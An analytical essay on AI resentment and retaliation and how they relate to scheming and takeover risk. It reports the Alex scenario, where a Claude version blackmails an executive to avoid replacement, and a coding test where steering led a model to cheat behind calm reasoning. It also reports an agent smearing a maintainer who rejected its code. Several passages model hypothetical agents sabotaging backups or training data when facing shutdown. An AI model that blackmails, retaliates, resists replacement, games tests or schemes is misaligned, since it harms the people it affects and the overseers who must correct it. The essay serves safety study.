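Llama-4-Scout and Gemma have the highest retaliation rates in the third column, but they captured nearly as often when nobody had wronged them, so they seem to favor capturing in general. Jain and Kumar suggest that capturing may have been a good move anyway. A high retaliation rate is therefore evidence of a grudge only if the rate falls when the injury is removed from the story.

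Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-Chat did respond to the story, though less vengefully than the second column suggests. Qwen-Plus changed its move on about 13 of the 40 boards but made only about five more captures, so at least four of the changes were not switches to retaliation. DeepSeek-Chat changed about eight moves for a net gain of two captures. A change of move need not affect whether the model retaliates. In the pair of positions Jain and Kumar print as an example, the model has rolled a 5 and can move either of two pieces, and both moves capture a piece belonging to the player who wronged it.

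Even a clear shift towards retaliation could have several explanations. The model might want to get even. It might be continuing the story as a human writer would, by having the injured player hit back. Or it might be drawing a sensible conclusion about its opponent. Jain and Kumar mention a version of the story in which the opponent captured the piece "despite having a safer option". Such an opponent is probably aggressive, which makes its pieces more dangerous to leave on the board. The search program Jain and Kumar use as a standard of good play never changed its move, but it ignores what an opponent has done before.

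The results for models that didn't respond are also hard to interpret. Qwen-2.5-7B made illegal moves about 39% of the time in the other tests, so its lack of response to the story may reflect how poorly it followed the game. Models also had trouble turning an attitude into moves. When Jain and Kumar told Qwen-Plus to play aggressively and put captures first, its capture rate fell from 42% to 15% on boards where it could move to safety instead. A model could likewise fail to retaliate because it didn't find the right piece.

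With 40 boards and no confidence intervals, differences of two or three points are too small to interpret. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026. A better test would use boards on which capturing the culprit clearly loses ground, because otherwise retaliation involves no sacrifice. It could also compare an opponent who chose to attack with one whose dice roll allowed no other move. A model that reacted only to the loss would treat both opponents alike, while one that followed the human pattern of resentment would retaliate only against the opponent who had a choice.

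### Anger inside Claude

The Ludo experiment recorded only which piece a model moved. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character who felt that emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them an emotion vector for each word, a pattern of activity associated with the concept. Researchers can measure how strongly a vector is present while the model works, and can also add it artificially, which they call steering.

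Claude's "angry" vector appears where we would expect anger in a person. It appeared when a user said that a coworker had taken credit for his project and won a promotion with it. It was also active throughout Claude's reasoning about a request to increase engagement among young, poorer users who spent heavily. In both cases, the person wronged was someone other than Claude. When a user complained that Claude's own last answer had been a waste of time, Claude thanked him for being direct and accepted the criticism. The "loving" vector rose as Claude began its reply, as it did in all eight conversations of this kind. So a small insult, at least, doesn't seem to set off anything like resentment.

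In a harsher test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from company emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive responsible for the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding a moderate amount of the "anger" vector raised the rate. When a large amount was added, the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with.

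These two reactions correspond fairly well to a threat and an act of revenge. Blackmail, like any threat, works only if the victim can avoid the harm by giving in. A model that exposes the affair at once hurts the executive but gives him no reason to keep the model running. A commitment theorist would consider only the moderate anger useful, because it seems to have made the model more willing to blackmail, while strong anger made it reveal the affair and lose its leverage.

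The researchers added this anger themselves, though, so the result doesn't show that the model gets angry when it learns it will be replaced. In the ordinary runs, they highlight the "desperate" vector, which spiked as the model reasoned about how few minutes it had left and decided on blackmail. Steering with "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering with "calm" made it less common. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the range as 0% to 72%. Turning down "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because hesitation had been holding the model back. Unsteered blackmail in this scenario therefore looks more like panic about being replaced than a grudge against the man responsible. Anthropic says the released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

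### Can a model hold a grudge?

Resentment that works as a commitment has to last from the wrong until the chance to retaliate, but the emotion vectors mostly don't last. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming passage. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to tracking the emotions in Claude's own part of the conversation. The researchers found no sign of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity as a mood might in a person.

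This doesn't rule out a grudge, because a language model can look back at everything in its current text. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that this lets it keep track of a character's emotions without storing them as a continuous state. If a model reads on page one that a supplier cheated it, it can refer back to this on page forty and write an angry reply. Its grudge would last as long as the record did. Deleting the page would end it, and a note in a file that the model reads every morning could keep it going for years. A person's anger usually cools even if he remembers the offence, but there is no obvious reason why a model's should.

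Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these vectors amount to emotions. They argue that anger in people changes how the whole mind works, including attention, decision speed and motivation. They think Claude has learned the concept of anger and that this concept affects its output as any other feature of the context would. They also cite brain research in which the same emotion shows up differently each time, whereas Claude's vectors are consistent.

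Goldenberg and Gross's point about motivation matters most here, because it is unclear whether steering gave Claude a new aim or only made it write the part of an angrier Alex. A furious character in a novel would also expose the affair. But they go too far when they say that nothing in the model corresponds to a shift of attention. Steering changes a language model's internal activity, and the weight the model gives to each earlier word depends on that activity. Researchers could measure whether anger narrows that weighting, as fear narrows human attention.

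The commitment theory may not require the anger to be real in their sense, because an agent that reliably acts out an angry character can make credible threats. But others have to be able to see the retaliation coming, and the study gives some reason to doubt that they could. In a separate test with coding tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly, steering with "desperate" made it cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. If anger can be hidden in the same way, a model might retaliate without first giving any sign that could deter others. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions could make this worse by teaching it to mask them.

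According to Anthropic, the emotion vectors come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict mostly human writing, and predicting what an angry customer will say requires some understanding of anger. Later training reduced how often the vectors for intense emotions such as "exasperated" were active, and increased how often those for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" were. This suggests that the model learned anger from people and that its developers then trained it to be less excitable. None of this points to competition with other agents. To test whether competition has an effect, researchers could train one copy of a model in contests and another on solitary tasks, then compare how each treats an opponent who has cheated it.

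### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent acted outside the laboratory in a way that looked very much like revenge. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work unsupervised. It submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands the code to take responsibility for every contribution.

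The agent then published a blog post about Shambaugh, which he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a post of his own listed in the AI Incident Database. The agent had gone through his record of contributions to make him look like a hypocrite and had searched the internet for personal information. It accused him of prejudice, said he had rejected the code because he felt threatened, and made up some of the details. In a second post, it listed lessons from the affair, including "Fight back" and that blog posts leave a permanent record of bad behaviour. It later apologised and continued to offer code to other projects.

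Strategy could explain much of this. Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code, and a permanent record of how it treats people who refuse might make the next maintainer more hesitant to reject its code. The posts also read as if they were written out of resentment, because they dwell more on Shambaugh's motives than on the rejected code. But public denunciations like these are common online, and a model trained on thousands of them could write another without any lasting wish to hurt anyone.

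The agent's later apology doesn't settle why it attacked Shambaugh. An agent seeking revenge would be slow to apologise after getting nothing it wanted. An agent trying to get its code accepted would have a reason to apologise once the attack had backfired, and an agent imitating people online might apologise because that is what people often do next. The attack also required little sacrifice, since an agent can write a blog post in minutes. We therefore can't tell from the episode whether the agent would have given anything up to see Shambaugh suffer.

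It is also unclear how much of this the agent did on its own. Shambaugh considers it "more than likely" that no human told it to attack him, but he bases this on how people often use such agents, starting them and looking in a week later, and not on evidence about this owner. When he wrote his post, he didn't know who had set the agent up or which model it ran on, and he hadn't seen its personality file, which the owner writes and the agent can add to. If that file contained an instruction never to back down, the agent's aggression came partly from its owner, even if nobody ordered the attack. The owner would then be in much the same position as Schelling's union official.

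Posts like these could deter people regardless of what produced them. Shambaugh wasn't swayed, but he believes a similar attack would already work on the right person, and a maintainer who has read his account knows that rejecting an agent's code may have unpleasant consequences. Because the maintainer can't tell which agents would retaliate, he may be more careful with all of them, which would benefit the harmless ones too, or he may refuse to deal with any of them.

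## What the mixed motive changes in arguments about AI scheming

A maintainer who fears an attack from an AI agent can refuse to deal with it. Developers who want to keep their own systems from turning on them need to know more about the possible motives, because a measure that placates a resentful system may do nothing to stop one that wants power.

### Defecting for a goal

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (not the psychologist Carlsmith who studied sentencing) sets out the goal-based account in detail in *Scheming AIs* (2023). His schemers may seek power for other AIs as well as for themselves. Performing well in training may be a good way to gain power, whatever the system wants it for. If so, a very wide range of goals would lead to scheming, while the goals that produce good performance without scheming are much more specific. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed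 system that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than humans and was trained by ordinary methods.

An AI system does not need to have been wronged to scheme. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question. It argues that talk of resentment makes the danger seem to depend on human-like hostility, when a system might seek resources or continued operation simply because they help with its task.

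Yet one of Carlsmith's examples is a person with plenty to resent. A worker under Big Brother makes widgets and shouts slogans as a loyalist would, because he wants to avoid re-education that might make him a real loyalist. Carlsmith's argument depends only on the worker's wish to keep his values, but a real person in his position would probably hate Big Brother too. In a footnote, Carlsmith says that comparisons with prisons and re-education camps keep being apt for AIs, and that this is one reason to be alarmed about whether AIs deserve moral concern.

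### Defecting over a wrong

The grievance account is harder to find in a pure form. Macé and colleagues come close, since they think training could produce a system that wants to harm those it believes have wronged it. A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, endorses the claim that without a credible effort on AI welfare, AI agents "might be especially willing to risk their skin" to change what would otherwise happen. In *Sympathy for the model or welfare concerns as takeover risk*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that models absorbed selfish desires from human writing, such as the desire not to be shut down or replaced, and sometimes do bad things because of them.

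Neither claim requires resentment, because an AI in bad conditions has less to lose by rebelling. Suppose cooperating is worth 10 to it, a successful rebellion 100 and a failed one 0. It rebels if its chance of success is above 10%. If worse treatment reduces the value of cooperating to 2, the threshold falls to 2%.

Resentment adds the satisfaction of hurting the developers, which the AI gets even from a failed rebellion, as long as the attempt does some damage. If p is its chance of success and r is that satisfaction, it now rebels when

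100p + r > 10.

With r = 6, a 4% chance of success is enough for the system to attack. With r above 10, it attacks even with no chance of success. A mild grievance therefore has much the same effect as bad conditions, but a strong one leads to attacks that a goal-driven system would never make.

Grievance might also weaken an AI's scruples. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an AI's incentive to take over depends partly on its attitude to the actions that would require, so something like a moral prohibition could restrain it. People who feel wronged often excuse themselves from such prohibitions. A system with a rule against sabotage might similarly decide that the rule doesn't protect developers who broke a promise, much as Khursheed and colleagues' models reasoned their way around their rules. The system could already want power for ordinary reasons, and the grievance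 would only give it an excuse to act.

### A disposition that training selected

Carlsmith considers schemers with unusual motives, such as loyalty to AIs as a group or a belief that "AI liberation" is good in itself. He asks why we should single out such a hypothesis, since it requires a very specific goal, whereas his main argument applies to almost any goal. People form loyalties of this kind, but he thinks inferring the same about AIs risks anthropomorphism unless we can explain why whatever produced these loyalties in humans would also apply to AIs.

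The commitment theory offers such an explanation for retaliation, since training can favour hitting back for the same reason that natural selection may have favoured it in people. This answers Carlsmith's objection, but it doesn't show that a vengeful AI is likely, because there is little evidence so far that training does favour retaliation.

The mixed motive also doesn't show that an AI would scheme. By Carlsmith's account, a schemer has to understand its situation, care about what happens beyond the episode (roughly, the period over which training directly scores it) and do well in training as a means to power. A tendency to retaliate against cheats involves none of these, but it could supply the long-term goal. A system that will still want to punish its developers next year has a reason to behave well until it is powerful enough to do so. It would then be a schemer, but its resentment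 wouldn't deter anyone while it stayed hidden.

### How their behaviour would differ

The middle column below describes an AI that reacts to bad treatment roughly as a person would, perhaps because it learned this from human writing. The last column describes an AI that retaliates because retaliation worked in training.

| | Goal-driven schemer | AI with a human-like grievance | AI with a trained retaliatory disposition |
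|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A good opportunity, or a threat to its goals | Treatment that seems to show contempt or bad faith | Acts like those that retaliation discouraged in training |
| Does it need to remember past treatment? | Only as a guide to what developers will do next | Yes | Yes |
| How does it use leverage? | Bargains if that helps, and otherwise keeps it secret | May waste it to hurt someone | Makes its threat known, then carries it out |
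| What if defection can't succeed? | Behaves well and waits | May do harm anyway | May do harm anyway |
| Does an apology help? | Only if better terms come with it | Often | Only if apologies ended conflicts in training |

Once provoked, the last two want the same thing, so a single attack may not show which one we are dealing with. They differ more in what provokes them. A human-like grievance should fade when the offender has a good excuse, but a system whose training partners never made mistakes might have learned to ignore excuses. It might also ignore insults that would enrage a person, because none of its partners ever gained anything by insulting it.

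Retaliation depends on memory, which creates a security problem. An outsider who can edit a language model's notes could invent a history of mistreatment and provoke the model into retaliating against someone innocent. A schemer would be harder to manipulate this way, because it would attack only if the false history changed what it expected to gain.

A reckless attack doesn't prove that an AI acted out of grievance either. Carlsmith points out that a schemer working for AIs in general needn't protect its own goals. It might sabotage its developers early and accept that training will then change it, because another AI could benefit later.

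### An AI learns that it will be replaced

Developers routinely replace AI models. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* reports that Claude Opus 3 was approaching retirement by January 2026 despite a loyal following. Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's software and has access to the training data of a newer model. On Monday, it learns that the newer model will replace it on Friday.

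A scheming model that is about to be replaced would care about its successor's goals. Carlsmith expects successive models' values to be closer to each other than to a typical human's, so the old model might accept replacement, or even leave its successor a way to escape. If it expects the successor to have different goals, it has a reason to corrupt the training data. If it thinks someone is watching, it may write excellent handover notes in the hope that somebody runs it again. But if its replacement is permanent, it has little to lose, and even a goal-driven system may try something unlikely to work.

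A system with a human-like grievance would care about how the company treated it. If managers had promised to keep it running for a year and then joked about the promise in emails, it might publish the emails even when it was too late to prevent its own shutdown. It would have less to resent if the company had gone bankrupt and had to switch everything off.

The system trained to retaliate would threaten to delete the company's backups if anyone replaced it. If the managers replaced it anyway, it would delete the backups, although it would gain nothing by doing so. But this assumes that it sees replacement as a wrong. If none of its training partners had threatened to replace it, it might hand over the work without complaint.

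Fear could also produce some of this behaviour. TeamDay's *Amanda Askell on Claude's Psychology and Model Welfare*, a summary of remarks by an Anthropic researcher, reports her concern that models apply human ideas too readily. If death is the closest comparison a model has for retirement, the model may default to fear. Claude's blackmail in Anthropic's experiments looked more like panic than a grudge. A promise to store the model's weights might calm a frightened system but not a resentful one.

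Experimenters could vary the scenario to tell these motives apart. A schemer should lose interest in sabotage if it learns that its successor shares its goals. A resentful agent should become more hostile if it learns that the company broke a promise, while a schemer should only become less trusting. An agent that does damage when it can't save itself, help another AI or influence anyone's later behaviour probably wants to do damage. But a schemer that recognises the test could give whatever answers look safest.

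### Missing emotions and angry words

Grievance can matter in AI systems even if they have no evolved emotions, because training can reward retaliation directly and models can copy it from people. The participant in the LessWrong discussion who described models' selfish desires says that pretraining also passed on evolved behaviours that make no sense for something that isn't alive. Whether a model feels anything matters for its welfare, but it doesn't change the harm to a company whose backups the model has deleted.

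An AI that speaks of grievance may be continuing a familiar kind of story, so its words alone don't show that it resents us. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real incidents in public sources, doesn't count extended role-play about sentience or "breaking free" as credible evidence of scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming with the search for language in apes. The comparison applies here because a chimpanzee that signs for a banana may have learned only which gestures bring bananas, and a model may likewise have learned only which complaints get a sympathetic reply.

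A schemer could also complain strategically. If developers make concessions to AIs that seem hurt, seeming hurt is an easy way to get more computing power or looser supervision. It can also make a threat believable, as Nixon hoped to do by seeming irrational. To test whether complaints are strategic, developers could check whether the system gives something up to hurt the supposed offender in secret. This is a better test than making it clear that no concession is available and seeing whether the complaints stop, because a resentful system would also stop if it had concluded that complaining was pointless.

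Even a false complaint may have lasting effects if a language model keeps notes and rereads them later. A model that invented a grievance on Monday to get better terms might read the complaint on Thursday, take it as true and act on it. This would resemble a person coming to feel a resentment they had only pretended to have, though nobody seems to have tested whether it happens in models.

### Fair treatment and bargains

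*Understand, align, cooperate* argues that many of the best ways to protect AI systems would also protect humans. This is plausible for a resentful system because fair treatment removes the cause of the resentment. Fair treatment can also help with a schemer, but only by making cooperation more valuable to it. *Consider granting AIs freedom* draws on Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* to argue for legal rights for this second reason. Rights would give AIs something to lose by stealing or rebelling, whether or not they can suffer.

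Some participants in the LessWrong discussion see concern for AI welfare as a danger. One fears that millions of conversations with likeable models will persuade the public to give AIs authority that a misaligned system would want anyway. Another objects to asking a model for its demands and granting some, and prefers standing commitments such as Anthropic's promise to store model weights. Another reason to prefer standing commitments is that if developers make concessions whenever a model protests, and later models learn from the results, training will reward protest and create the retaliatory disposition the developers wanted to avoid.

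Deals rely more openly on self-interest. Stastny, Järviniemi and a co-author (2025), in *Making deals with early schemers*, suggest paying misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over, in return for admitting their misalignment and cooperating. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) shows how cheap such deals might be. If an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, its price is more than half the universe. Forethought therefore recommends training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them. In its main example, an AI with wealth of w dollars has utility

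u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

which never exceeds 1, even if the AI owns everything. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and a failed one leaves the AI with nothing. Suppose it also thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will pay the x dollars they promise. It cooperates if

0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

About $394 is enough, which works out at roughly 10 cents a day.

This calculation leaves out resentment. Suppose that hurting its developers is worth r to the AI, so the right-hand side becomes 0.5 + r. The left-hand side can never exceed 0.51, so no payment is large enough if r is above 0.01. If the AI were instead 99% sure that humans would pay, about $70 would be enough for an AI with no grudge, and about $93 would be enough for an AI with r = 0.1. Convincing a resentful AI that the money will arrive can therefore matter far more than raising the offer.

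That may be difficult. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AIs are poorly placed to judge our promises because humans have so much control over them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests focusing on deals that people can complete soon and the AI can verify. It also isn't clear who the other party is. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* raises the question of whether a deal covers only a brief interaction. Paying one copy of a model may also do little about a wrong that another copy remembers.

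A low offer could also backfire. Someone who turns down €1 out of €4 might also refuse 10 cents for a day's work worth thousands, and an AI that learned its reactions from people might do the same. Forethought recommends paying more than the minimum, perhaps a thousand times as much, partly because AIs may not be perfectly rational and partly because it may be the right thing to do.

### Threats against the AI, and less spite

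Developers can also try to deter an AI from rebelling by threatening to shut it down or retrain it. The threat is usually believable because they would want to do this to a rebellious system anyway. But as Forethought notes, a misaligned AI that openly pursues its goals can expect modification or shutdown even if it doesn't rebel. It then has little to lose by rebelling. Cooperation has to be clearly better for the AI than punishment, so deterrence works best alongside fair treatment or a deal. If the system is resentful, a harsh threat may also increase r and provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

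Limiting what a system can damage is safer because it works whatever the system's motive. In Friedman and Singh's model, an avenger inflicts harm of v/c, where v is its vengefulness and c is what it gives up for each unit of harm, so doubling c halves the damage. Such limits also leave a schemer fewer good opportunities.

Training an AI to be less spiteful would not change a schemer's other goals, but it could make a failure less terrible. Macé and colleagues worry that a spiteful AI is less deterred by a destructive conflict, because the other side suffers too, and finds victory more rewarding, because the other side ends up with less. Agents tend to protect their preferences from change, so an early reduction in spite might last even if developers fail to give the AI the goals they intended.

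### Would a less spiteful AI be exploited?

If vengefulness protects an agent from cheats, removing it could leave the agent exposed. Macé and colleagues accept that an aligned AI might get worse deals from misaligned competitors if it looks less spiteful.

They expect the effect to be small because the competitors may not react much. A competitor may know little about what shaped the AI's preferences, or may have committed to a strategy that doesn't depend on those preferences. They also think reducing spite is most likely to make a difference where alignment has failed, in which case the AI that gets worse deals would be one whose goals we don't share. They consider reducing spite moderately more likely to do good than harm.

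The first reason is sound if competitors can't see how spiteful an AI is, because then its spite wasn't protecting it and nothing is lost by removing that spite. But a company that publishes its training methods tells competitors what it has changed. The argument about failed alignment is also weaker for an AI that is only partly misaligned. If such an AI still cares about some of what we value, we lose something when a worse AI takes advantage of it.

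### Punishing only to deter

The objection assumes that an AI needs spite to deter bad behaviour. Macé and colleagues want AIs to punish bad behaviour only to prevent more of it, not to hurt the offender. Such an AI could still make believable threats if it expects to deal with others again. In the trust game, player 1 loses 0.6 when she punishes a cheat, and each betrayal leaves her 2 worse off than an honest deal would. Punishing therefore benefits her if it prevents more than 0.3 later betrayals on average. An AI that runs as thousands of copies, and whose partners can check its record, could often meet that condition.

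An AI that punishes only for the sake of later benefits would have no reason to punish at a last encounter, or where nobody else would hear of the punishment. Macé and colleagues mention updateless punishment policies as a possible answer. An agent following such a policy would punish even then, and it can fix the punishment at 1.2 when an avenger might take 4. But Macé and colleagues think it may be difficult in practice to train an AI to do this.

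Others would also have to know about the policy. Carlsmith discusses the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that one AI could find a binding promise in another's code. He notes that with neural networks like today's, one AI would have to be able to alter its own weights and the other to interpret them, and he considers both strong assumptions. A threat would be just as hard to verify. Developers could install the policy, so the AI wouldn't have to alter its own weights, but a rival would still need some way to check that it was there.

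Schelling's method avoids having to read minds or weights. If player 2 leaves a deposit of more than 1 with a third party, which he forfeits if he cheats, he has no reason to cheat, and nobody has to believe anything about player 1. This works only while someone can enforce the forfeit. A rival that is about to become too powerful for any court to restrain, and will never need another deal, has little to fear from an AI that punishes only when it expects punishment to help. The rival would have more to fear from a vengeful AI, but if it attacked anyway, the vengeful AI would go on doing damage after there was nothing left to protect.
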